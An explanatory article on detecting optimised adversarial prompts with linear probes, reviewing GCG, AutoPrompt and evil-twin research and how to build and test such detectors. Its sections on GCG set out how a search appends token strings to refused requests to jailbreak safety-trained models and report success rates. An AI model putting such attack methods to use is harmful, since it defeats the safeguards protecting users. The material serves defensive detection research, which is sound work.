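# Detecting optimised adversarial prompts with linear probes on language-model activations

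## Optimised prompts, activations and linear probes

A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and predicts what text should follow. Most prompts are sentences that a person wrote. A computer can also search for a prompt, swapping pieces of text in and out until the model produces some chosen output. The string that comes out of such a search is an optimised prompt, and it often looks like nonsense. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, give this pair for Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model with 1.4 billion parameters:

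- Natural prompt: "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website."
- Optimised prompt: `onas books auored A gateway URL:** EzAzureongeOm orn Yorker OKnote?).`

The search aimed for an "evil twin" of the readable sentence, meaning a string that gives Pythia nearly the same distribution of outputs. *Intriguing properties of language models*, George Washington University's web summary of the same research, shows another twin, a jumble of Latin and Cyrillic fragments that stands in for "What are the risks of AI?" Both versions of that question get an answer that begins by listing issues with AI. Neither twin is a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent, because each replaces a harmless request.

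Anyone can tell the two Pythia prompts apart by looking. Can a very simple classifier also tell them apart, using only the numbers that the model computes internally? If it can, it may only be detecting that the second string is gibberish, as a person would, and not that a search produced it. The answer matters in practice because Melamed and colleagues suggest that a company running a model could use such a classifier to flag optimised jailbreaks before the model has finished processing them.

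### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are fragments of words, which is why the example contains "auored" and "orn". To get prompts that were easier to study, Melamed and colleagues also trained a small model on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 46,137 whole words. Its optimised prompts consist of real words in no sensible order, such as one that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw".

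The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position by itself. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. At a given token position, the vector after layer ℓ is

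h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is what attention adds and m(ℓ) is what the MLP adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Each number in it is an activation. The children's-story model has 6 layers and 512 activations per layer at each token, while a model with 8 billion parameters may have 32 layers and 4,096.

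Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. One could rotate it, and rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. So theory gives no particular reason to expect a single activation to mean something by itself. This leaves open how well a k-sparse probe, which may use only k activations from a layer, can perform.

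Detectors usually use the last token's vector. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) explains that each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt. The model also predicts the next token from that position.

A drawback of this choice is that a classifier using last-token activations could pick up a good deal from how a prompt ends. The last vector starts out as the vector of the last token, and in the Pythia pair one prompt ends in a full stop and the other in `?).`. When Melamed and colleagues removed tokens one at a time, removing these final tokens changed the model's output most in both prompts.

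### From AutoPrompt to GCG

Text is awkward to optimise because it is discrete, so a program cannot make a word one per cent more like another word in the way it can make a pixel one per cent brighter. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used gradients to address this problem when looking for small changes that would fool a text classifier. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, which has a one in that character's slot and zeros everywhere else. The gradient of the classifier's error with respect to that vector then gives an estimate of which character swap would increase the error most.

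Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language models in *AutoPrompt*, to find out what a model had learned in training rather than to attack it. They added a few "trigger" tokens to a film review and searched for the tokens that best led the model to fill in a blank with a word indicating whether the review was favourable. For RoBERTa, the search produced "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With this prompt, the model classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a prompt the researchers had written by hand.

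Three years later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) as an attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They added a string of tokens to requests that a safety-trained model would normally refuse, and searched for the string that made the model most likely to begin its response by complying. GCG differs only slightly from AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position at each step and tries replacements there, whereas GCG tries replacements across all the positions it may change. When the two methods were tested on forcing the model Vicuna to produce an exact target text, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%.

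GCG starts from an arbitrary string and repeats four steps:

1. **Gradient.** It computes the loss, a number that is low when the model's output is close to the desired one, and the gradient of that loss at each position. This gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change for every possible token swap.
2. **Candidates.** It shortlists the most promising tokens for each position and draws a random batch of new prompts from the shortlist, each with one token changed.
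3. **Loss check.** It runs the model on every prompt in the batch and computes the true loss.
4. **Replacement.** It keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and begins again.

The shortlist is needed because, with the vocabulary of the children's-story model, a ten-token prompt has about 461,000 possible single-token swaps, far too many to test at every step. The loss check is needed because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so its estimate for a token swap, which is a discrete change, can be badly wrong.

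The loss determines what kind of prompt GCG looks for, such as a jailbreak or an evil twin, and nothing else in the loop refers to harm or readability. The results tend to be gibberish because the usual losses do not penalise it, but a researcher can add such a penalty. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes an extension of GCG called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which looks for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of a model while also scoring them for fluency. It returns a range of prompts, from fluent ones with a weak effect to garbled ones with a strong effect. In their own experiments with GCG, Cardoso and colleagues found that the starting string mattered a great deal and that parallel searches often finished with very different losses. The optimised prompt that a search finds may therefore be one of many.

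### GCG research in 2025 and 2026

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GCG as a jailbreak on three newer models, using GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were harmful. It succeeded in 62.6% of cases on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on one with 20 billion. They attribute the decline to size, but differences in safety training may also explain it, since each model comes from a different developer, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A cruder test, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 93.3% on the smallest model.

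Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, compared the search methods themselves in a more controlled way. They gave 14 methods the same computing budget on four open models with roughly 8 to 26 billion parameters, and ranked them by the lowest loss each one reached. Two variants of GCG ranked best, PAL with an average rank of about 3 and MAC with about 3.5. The original GCG averaged about 4.5, and HotFlip came last. Surprisingly, RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, averaged about 5, roughly level with GCG. Much of GCG's power seems to come from checking the loss of many candidates, and less of it from the gradient than the name suggests. For detection, then, "optimised" has to mean that a search found the prompt, whether or not the search used gradients.

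Melamed and colleagues limited their evil-twin experiments to models of up to 3 billion parameters because the search needs so much memory and computation. By 2026 others were running such searches on models several times larger, so the experiments could in principle be repeated at that scale. Researchers also use GCG, a 2023 algorithm, outside security. Ben-Tov and Sharif used it to recover a text prompt from a generated image. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) includes it in work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

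### The linear probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the probe as a way to examine a neural network one layer at a time. A researcher records the activations at a layer and trains a linear classifier to predict a label from them, leaving the network unchanged. If the classifier does well on unseen examples, that layer's activations contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract.

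For optimised prompts, the usual probe is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. To compute w·x, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The bias b shifts this total up or down. The rest of the formula converts the total into p, a value between 0 and 1 that is the probe's estimate of the probability that the prompt is optimised.

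In an invented model with only two activations, a probe might have w = (1.2, −0.8) and b = −0.5. If a prompt gives the activations (2.0, 0.5), the total is 1.2 × 2.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82 and the probe classifies the prompt as optimised. If a second prompt gives (0.3, 1.0), the total is 0.36 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.94, so p is about 0.28 and the probe classifies it as natural. With a cut-off of p = 0.5, the boundary between the two classes is the straight line where the total is zero. A real probe on the children's-story model would have up to 512 weights instead of two, and its boundary would be a flat surface in 512 dimensions.

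Training looks for the weights and bias that make the average penalty across the training examples as small as possible. The penalty for each example is −ln(p) if the prompt is optimised and −ln(1 − p) if it is natural. If both invented prompts were optimised, the penalty would be 0.20 for the first and 1.27 for the second, which the probe got wrong. Researchers commonly add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from simply fitting the quirks of its training examples.

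The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) computes a weighted sum at every token, rather than only the last, and averages the results over the whole text. This should make it less dependent on how a prompt ends.

A probe can find information that doesn't show up in a model's answers, and it can also miss information that affects the output. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked models yes-or-no questions in which the evidence given contradicted common sense. A probe on the last-token activations recovered the answer that the evidence supported about 97% of the time, while the models' answers were right only about half the time. Kulumba and colleagues studied a model in which a short Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. For much of the middle of the network, a probe for French found almost nothing, yet disrupting the last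 position at any of those layers stopped the switch. The probe had learned how the model represents ordinary French text, and the signal from the Latin phrase evidently took another form.

### Optimised, unnatural and harmful

Much of the confusion about detecting these prompts comes from treating three properties as one. A prompt is optimised if a search chose its tokens to meet some objective, unnatural if its form departs from ordinary language, and harmful if it asks for or causes harm. Each property can occur without the other two, as the first three rows of this table show.

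| Prompt | Optimised | Unnatural | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt from the fluent end of EPO's range, found to activate a harmless feature | Yes | No | No |
| "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come" | No | Yes | No |
| A plainly worded request for help breaking into a stranger's email | No | No | Yes |
| AutoPrompt's "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A harmful request followed by a GCG string | Yes | Yes | Yes |

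The term "prompt optimisation" adds to the confusion because it often refers to rewriting prompts to improve them, rather than searching token by token for a prompt that produces a chosen output. In *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers*, for instance, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) improve prompts by giving them clear, interpretable merits.

The jumbled sentence in the second row comes from Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few tokens at random. Then they trained a linear probe on last-token activations to tell the damaged sentences from the intact ones. The probe also predicted grammaticality on benchmarks compiled by people, and did so better than the model's own estimates of sentence probability. Text can therefore be unnatural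 in at least two ways, by being ungrammatical or by being improbable. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make that mistake, and a grammatical sentence can be very improbable. Perplexity, a common statistic for spotting strange text, measures only how improbable the text is.

A probe could learn to pick out the damaged sentences even though no search produced them, which is a problem for detecting optimisation. The Pythia string at the start is both optimised and unnatural, and its natural counterpart is neither, so a probe that separates the two could be responding to either difference. High accuracy on such pairs cannot show which difference the probe detects. Finding out requires also testing the probe on gibberish that no search has optimised.

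## Building the natural and optimised prompt sets

A researcher needs many natural and many optimised prompts to train a probe. Natural prompts are easy to collect, but optimised ones take a lot of computation because each requires a separate search of up to several hundred steps. The search settings also affect what a probe can later detect. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) introduced the evil-twin method, which Melamed and colleagues used again in 2025 to make the prompts for their probes.

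### Finding an evil twin

Call the natural prompt p* and the candidate twin p. For any continuation d, the model gives a probability P(d | p), which is the product of the probabilities of d's tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model p* and sample n continuations, d₁ to dₙ. In 2024 Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 for each prompt.
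2. Estimate how far the candidate's output distribution lies from the natural prompt's:

   KL(p*‖p) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [ln P(dᵢ | p*) − ln P(dᵢ | p)]

3. Starting from a string with a fixed number of tokens, use GCG to swap tokens so that the estimate falls.
4. Stop when the estimate is below a chosen threshold, or when the steps run out.

Suppose three sampled continuations have log-probabilities of −20, −25 and −30 after the natural prompt, and −23, −31 and −33 after the candidate. The differences are 3, 6 and 3, and their mean, 4, is the estimated KL divergence.

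Only the second term in the formula depends on the candidate, so the search can ignore the first term and look for the string that makes the sampled continuations most probable. This is a maximum-likelihood problem. The search doesn't use the natural prompt after sampling, so it doesn't reward the twin for matching that prompt's wording.

Measured by KL divergence, gibberish can match a prompt more closely than a readable paraphrase does. For "Describe the star formation process", Melamed and colleagues found a twin for the model Vicuna-7B, `Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect`, with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4's readable attempt at the same prompt, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3.

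A divergence of 5 means that the natural prompt's continuations are typically about 148 times less probable after the twin (e⁵ ≈ 148). This figure covers the whole continuation. Spread evenly over 50 tokens, it makes each token only about 10% less probable. However, a twin that behaved like the natural prompt 0.7% of the time and did something unrelated otherwise could also score 5, because all the samples come from the natural prompt. To rule this out, a builder can sample from the twin too and compute the divergence in the other direction. It is also sensible to check the final twin on fresh continuations, since the search may have overfitted to the ones it used.

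GCG can start from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from GPT-4's guess at a prompt that could have produced the sampled continuations (a warm start). Warm starts gave the closer twin for about 90% of the 100 prompts on which Melamed and colleagues compared the two, but they can leave a lot of readable text behind. One warm-start twin, for a request to compare active and regular listening, was `priewererve difference between active and regular listeningUP`. Detecting such strings is a different task from detecting cold-start gibberish. The 2025 prompts were built from cold starts.

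### The 2025 prompts and the filter

For the 2025 experiments, Melamed and colleagues ran searches on 17 open models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families. For each model they took 1,200 natural prompts, 300 each from three instruction datasets (Alpaca, OpenHermes-2.5 and Dolly-15k) and from WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. They also used 5,000 prompts for their word-level children's-story model.

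Each search ran for up to 500 steps and stopped early if the divergence reached 5.0 or less. Twins with a divergence above 10.0 were then discarded. The share kept varied considerably, as these examples show. A base model has had only its initial training on text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests.

| Model | Natural prompts | Twins kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
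| Gemma 2 2B, base | 1,200 | 1,156 | 96% |
| Pythia-1.4B, base | 1,200 | 1,121 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 1,200 | 1,079 | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 1,200 | 624 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 1,200 | 532 | 44% |
| Word-level story model | 5,000 | 2,043 | 41% |

Across the 17 open models, 15,609 of 20,400 twins (about 77%) passed the filter. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. Of the eight models with both base and tuned versions, five had more twins pass with the base version and three with the tuned version. Success also depends on the set-up. In 2024 Melamed and colleagues made cold-start twins on Pythia-1.4B for 100 sentences from another dataset, and the average divergence was about 18, so a typical twin would have failed the later filter.

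The filter makes sense for studying twins that work, but it leaves a selected sample because it excludes strings from failed searches, which are also optimised. For the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, more than half of the strings that the searches produced are missing from the final set.

The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find 20-token prompts that made a model produce an exact target text. With Vicuna-7B, the search succeeded for 91% of targets of up to 10 tokens, but for fewer than 20% of those longer than 22 tokens. It succeeded for 66% of targets from Wikipedia, but only 35% from corporate emails. Keeping only the successful prompts would therefore favour short targets and certain sources. The same could happen with evil twins, and the four datasets would then contribute unequally after filtering.

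A builder could keep the optimised prompts that imitate their natural counterparts badly as a separate test set. They come from the same search as the successful ones and probably contain similar tokens. If a probe flags both groups equally often, its detections do not depend on how well an optimised prompt imitates its natural counterpart.

### Differences visible in the text

Natural and optimised prompts differ in several ways measurable without running the model. Melamed and colleagues measured how often each token occurs in the training data of the word-level model and of Pythia-1.4B, the two models whose training data they could examine. Optimised prompts used rarer tokens than natural prompts.

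They also compared how evenly each class spreads its use of tokens. In ordinary language a few tokens, such as "the" and the full stop, account for a large share of the text, and frequency falls away roughly as a power law. Normalised entropy puts a number on this:

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ / ln V

Here qᵢ is token i's share of all the tokens in the set, and V is the number of different tokens. If every token is equally common, H is 1. With four tokens whose shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, H is about 0.68.

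For the word-level model, H was 0.8968 for optimised prompts and 0.7102 for natural ones. For Pythia, it was 0.9338 for optimised prompts and 0.7988 for natural ones. The optimised prompts lack the heavy repetition of common words found in ordinary text.

Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens give the search a stronger signal because the model has had little training on them. A simpler explanation may be that most entries in a large vocabulary are rare, so any process that picks tokens without regard to frequency will pick mostly rare ones. If so, a random prompt drawn evenly from the vocabulary would contain just as many rare tokens, which is one reason to include random prompts as a third class. Cherepanova and Zou found that their GCG prompts were about as improbable to LLaMA2-7B as random strings, though each token was slightly more predictable from the one before it. Differences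 this large might be enough for a classifier that uses only token statistics to tell optimised prompts from natural ones.

Parts of speech separate natural from optimised prompts less well. Melamed and colleagues labelled the part of speech of each token and ranked the tokens by how much the output changed when they removed each one. In optimised prompts, nouns were the most common category at nearly every rank, although punctuation was more common among the most influential tokens in base models. Natural prompts also depended mainly on nouns and punctuation. The labels for optimised prompts may be less reliable, because spaCy, the software that assigned them, is built for ordinary sentences.

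Length is an easier clue. In the two pairs that Melamed and colleagues print for the word-level model, the natural prompts have 11 tokens each and their optimised twins have 20. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2025) uses a set with the opposite imbalance, in which the optimised prompts have 10 tokens and the natural ones average 39. If the last token's activations contain some information about its position, a probe could do well on either set by detecting length and then fail on the other.

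The final token is another possible clue, as in the Pythia pair about a book recommendation website, though the endings of optimised prompts are less strange than the rest. Rakotonirina and colleagues counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in Pythia's training data. Most pairs inside the optimised prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by a prompt's last token and the output's first token is about as common as a pair in natural text.

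### Do optimised prompts contain filler?

Many tokens in an evil twin appear to do nothing. If they do nothing, a probe might detect tokens left over from the search rather than those that produce the output. In 2024, Melamed and colleagues tested whether such tokens matter. They took 100 natural prompts and their twins, replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word, and measured the KL divergence between the intact and altered prompts. A replacement generally changed the output more in the twins than in the natural prompts, although the researchers had expected many tokens to make no difference.

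Rakotonirina and colleagues had Pythia-6.9B continue Wikipedia passages, always choosing the most probable next token. For each continuation, they searched for a 10-token prompt that produced exactly the same text, and kept only the 208 cases that succeeded. They then removed tokens from each optimised prompt one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts and removed roughly 20% of all tokens.

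Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the training data. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some tokens, which they call fillers, had hundreds. Others could be replaced only by a few related words, such as "Tehran" by "Iran". The last token could almost never be replaced without ruining the continuation.

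The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The median token in the second experiment had 15 working substitutes out of 10,000, or 0.15%, so almost any replacement for a typical token would change the continuation. The 2024 experiment tried only one. The measures also differ, since small changes in the probabilities affect KL divergence but can leave a continuation of the most probable tokens unchanged. The 2024 test also stopped at the sixth token, so it never reached the last token of longer prompts.

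When Rakotonirina and colleagues shortened natural prompts in the same way, they could remove about 61% of the tokens, three times the share for optimised prompts. This agrees with the 2024 result that natural prompts tolerate changes better, although the natural prompts here were about four times as long and so had more room for redundancy. Cherepanova and Zou also found their optimised prompts fragile, as removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of them.

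Other evidence favours the filler view. Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential token had a far larger effect than removing any other. In one word-level twin, removing the final full stop changed the output by a KL divergence of 16.23, compared with 2.75 for the next most influential token and 0.74 for the third. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled strings that a model could translate back into the original text. Removing words from these strings that also appeared in the original generally changed the model's final-layer vector more than removing other tokens. However, the search began with the original's own words in shuffled order, mixed with exclamation marks, and the results were much worse when those words were barred. The amount of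 filler in a set probably depends on how the search began.

On balance, optimised prompts contain some tokens that have little effect, but fewer than their appearance suggests. Removing these tokens is a practical way to test whether a probe relies on them. In the experiment by Rakotonirina and colleagues, 47% of the removed tokens were digits, punctuation, code fragments or similar, compared with 24% of the tokens that were kept. If a probe's accuracy drops sharply on the shortened prompts, the removed tokens were probably helping it.

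### Matching the two classes

Melamed and colleagues do not describe matching the prompts for length or final token, and they do not say how they split the pairs between training and testing. Someone building a new set can address all three.

Length is the simplest property to match, because GCG needs a set number of tokens from the start. Each optimised prompt can have as many tokens as its natural partner. Very short prompts may be a problem, since Rakotonirina and colleagues found that fewer than 10 tokens were usually not enough to reproduce a continuation. Longer natural prompts may then be a better choice.

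To make both prompts end in the same token, the builder can copy the natural prompt's last token into the twin and let GCG change only the others. With an instruction-tuned model, the builder can instead read the activations at the end of the standard formatting that follows every user message. Either way, the last position starts from the same vector in both prompts, so any difference there must come from earlier in the text.

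In 2024 Melamed and colleagues also removed some of the strangest tokens by barring about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary, allowing only those that appeared in a collection of English text. The twins had fewer special characters, and their divergences were about as low as before. Penalising improbable text made the twins more fluent but usually less close to the original. Sets made in these ways would give a probe a harder and more informative test.

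A natural prompt and all its optimised twins should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. A twin often shares content with its natural partner, as when the twin of a request for a web address contains "URL". If the twin is in the training data and its partner is in the test data, a probe that has learned to associate the topic with optimised prompts will misclassify the partner, and its measured accuracy will be too low. Splitting several twins of one natural prompt could make accuracy look too high, because they share a label. If the filter removes a twin, its natural partner should go too, so that each topic appears under both labels.

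Finally, the prompts should come from several sources, with at least one held back for testing, because a probe can score well on the datasets it was trained on and fail on others. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show this in *False Sense of Security*, although their probes detected harmful prompts rather than optimised ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset scored 99.4% on new examples from those datasets, but only 7.5% on HarmBench, a harmful dataset it had not seen. They also rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping the same structure and length, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes still labelled most of the rewritten prompts as harmful.

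Pairing protects against part of this problem because each dataset supplies both natural prompts and their optimised counterparts. But traces of the source can still appear in an optimised string. Cherepanova and Zou found that prompts optimised to produce Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", though neither word appeared in the sentences. With the four datasets from 2025, a builder could train a probe on the three instruction sets and test it on WikiText, whose text is the least like the others.

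## Training a probe on each layer and what it detects

Training the probes takes far less computation than making the prompts. The model reads each prompt once, and fitting a logistic regression to the recorded activations usually takes seconds. The procedure is:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activations at one layer, usually those at the last token.
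3. Calculate each activation's mean and standard deviation over the training prompts, and use these values to scale both sets.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the training prompts.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test prompts.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every layer, keeping the same split.

Training a probe on each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. The residual stream carries information forward, so high accuracy at layer 10 may depend on information already present at layer 3. A rise in accuracy from one layer to the next is more informative because it suggests that the later layer made the two classes easier to separate linearly.

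Picking the best layer is also a form of fitting. Suppose 24 probes are no better than chance and a researcher tests each on 200 prompts. A typical probe would score within 3.5 points of 50%, but if the probes were independent, the best of them would score about 57% by luck. Choosing the layer on a third set of prompts, separate from the training and test sets, avoids this bias.

### Scaling and regularisation

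Some activations are hundreds of times larger than others. Scaling puts them on the same footing:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is an activation's mean over the training prompts and σ is its standard deviation. If an activation has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, a value of 90 becomes 2. If another has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value of 0.2 also becomes 2. Without scaling, the second activation would need a weight 400 times as large to have the same influence, and a penalty on large weights would tend to reduce its contribution to the probe's output.

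μ and σ should be calculated without the test prompts, because a detector in use will receive prompts that were not available during training. Including the test prompts in this calculation usually does little harm. Using them to help choose which activations to give the probe is worse, because some activations will separate those particular prompts by chance.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to avoid both leaks in probes that sort ordinary texts by sentiment or subject. The researchers split the training data into five parts. For each of six penalty strengths, they trained the probe on four parts and scored it on the fifth, rotating so that each part was used once for scoring. They repeated the scaling and the choice of inputs every time. They then refitted the probe on all the training data with the best penalty strength. They also removed any test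 text that appeared in the training data.

The penalty matters because a probe often has more input activations than training examples. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 activations per token at each layer, but its 624 filtered twins and their originals make only 1,248 prompts. A flat boundary in d dimensions can almost always divide d + 1 points in any way. Without a penalty, a probe that uses every activation could therefore score 100% on these training prompts even if their labels were random, so its accuracy has to be measured on other prompts. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure is a useful check. Test accuracy should fall to about 50%, and if it stays well above that, information is leaking from the test set.

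The two common penalties on a probe's weights are L2 and L1. An L2 penalty adds λΣwᵢ² to the training loss and shrinks all the weights. An L1 penalty adds λΣ|wᵢ| and sets many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses fewer activations. A larger λ makes either penalty stronger.

### What the last token gives away

The last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt, but it also contains the token itself. If e is the vector that the last token starts with, the weighted sum at layer ℓ is

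w·h(ℓ) = w·e + Σⱼ w·[a(j) + m(j)]

where j runs over the layers from 1 to ℓ. The term w·e depends on which token comes last and not on the words before it. The remaining terms can bring in context, though they depend on the last token too.

The four pairs that Melamed and colleagues print show why this matters:

| Model | Natural prompt ends in | Optimised prompt ends in |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level story model | `.` | `.` |
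| Word-level story model | `.` | `!` |
| Pythia-1.4B | `.` | `?).` |
| Pythia-1.4B | `.,` | `$),` |

Both prompts in the first pair end in a full stop, so w·e is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. A probe that separates them must be using information from earlier in the text or from the prompt's length. In the other three pairs, the final token might be enough to separate the prompts.

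Suppose 80% of natural prompts and 20% of optimised prompts end in a full stop. A rule that labels a prompt natural if it ends in a full stop, and optimised otherwise, would be 80% accurate without using the rest of the text.

A researcher can measure how much the final token's identity contributes to a probe's accuracy by training a probe at layer 0, on the last token's vector before any attention. In models such as Pythia and Llama, which bring in word order only through attention, this vector contains only the token's identity. If the layer-0 probe scores 80%, a later probe that scores 90% improves on it by 10 points, even though it is 40 points above chance. A researcher can also test the later probes only on pairs that share a final token, although there may be few such pairs.

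### Averaging over tokens

Averaging activations over the whole prompt makes the ending less important. At layer 0, however, the result is just the mean of the prompt's token vectors, so the probe classifies the prompt by its vocabulary. Optimised prompts contain many rare tokens, and all of them contribute to the average. An averaged probe could therefore detect optimised prompts better than a last-token probe while revealing less about how the model processes them.

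Averaging activations over tokens can also reveal a prompt's length. In many language models, a few activations are far larger at the first token than elsewhere. If one of them is 1,000 at the first token and close to zero afterwards, its average is about 91 in an 11-token prompt and 50 in a 20-token prompt. The word-level natural and optimised prompts in the table have 11 and 20 tokens respectively. Leaving out the first token, or scaling each token's vector to the same length before averaging, should reduce the problem.

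*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares the last token and the plain average with two alternatives: the largest value each activation reaches in the text, and an average that weights some tokens more heavily. The latter two may suit a long readable request with a short optimised string attached. If 10 of 200 tokens are optimised, they contribute only 5% of a plain average, but one of them can still set the maximum.

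### Residual stream or feed-forward units

A probe can also read the inside of a layer's MLP, often called the feed-forward network. This network first turns the vector x at one token position into a larger set of units,

u = f(Kx + b)

where K is a matrix, b is a list of biases and f is a non-linear function that works on each unit separately. It then combines the units into the vector m(ℓ) that it adds to the residual stream. The children's-story model has 2,048 of these units in each layer, compared with 512 activations in the residual stream.

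Because f acts on each unit separately, the units can't be rotated freely without changing what the model does, whereas the residual stream can. A single unit is therefore more likely than a single residual-stream coordinate to respond to something recognisable. This matters little for a probe that uses every activation, but it can matter a great deal when an L1 penalty or a limit on the number of activations restricts the probe to a subset of them.

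A probe on the residual stream may detect information that an earlier layer added, whereas a probe on a layer's MLP units shows that the MLP in that layer responded differently to the two kinds of prompt. The units take their input from the residual stream, though, so the identity of the last token can affect them too.

### The AutoPrompt experiment of 2023

The first of the two main experiments used feed-forward units. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) studied OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, which have 24 layers each. They had the models recall facts, such as the continent a place belongs to. One human-written template for this task was "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and Y is the answer the model must supply. AutoPrompt, the predecessor of GCG, found the template "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", which worked better than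 reasonable human-written templates on OPT-1.3b.

For each task, Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt from 10 random starting points. They made all its templates five tokens long, the average length of the human ones. They then dropped any template that gave the right answer 10% of the time or less, and any task that no longer had templates of every type. This left 21 tasks for the smaller model and 24 for the larger one. To get examples for the classifier, they filled each template with 10 randomly chosen subjects.

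Kervadec and colleagues split the examples by task, so that no task appeared in both the training and test sets. For OPT-350m they typically trained on 16 tasks and tested on the other five, and for OPT-1.3b they trained on 18 and tested on six. With a random split, the continent template might appear with one island in the training set and another in the test set, and the probe could score well just by recognising the template. When the data is split by task, learning to associate words about continents with AutoPrompt doesn't help the probe on test tasks about something else.

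They made four such divisions and trained the probe with five random seeds on each, for 20 runs per layer. The probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which set about 99.5% of its weights to zero. Each test set had equal numbers of human and AutoPrompt examples, so chance accuracy was 50%.

Accuracy was well above 50% at every layer of both models, and typically very high. Kervadec and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers. The test sets were less varied than you would expect from their size. Five test tasks, with an average of 5.9 human templates each, contain only about 30 human templates. Filling each template with 10 subjects gives about 300 examples, but examples made from the same template are very similar.

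Kervadec and colleagues also tested a third type of prompt, made of vectors that were optimised directly and did not have to correspond to tokens in the vocabulary, so a user could not type them. The probes generally distinguished AutoPrompt's templates from these vector sequences more easily than from human templates. By this measure, AutoPrompt's strings are closer to ordinary language than to the vector sequences.

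A separate comparison of which units each template activates supports the classifier result. Kervadec and colleagues counted a unit as active for a template if it was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects. They divided the number of units that two templates both activated by the number that either one activated. Templates of the same type shared 33% to 66% of their active units, while templates of different types shared 13% to 26%. The overlap between types tended to be higher in the larger model, so the gap between same-type and different-type overlap might shrink with scale, but two models are too few to tell.

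### What the AutoPrompt probes could be detecting

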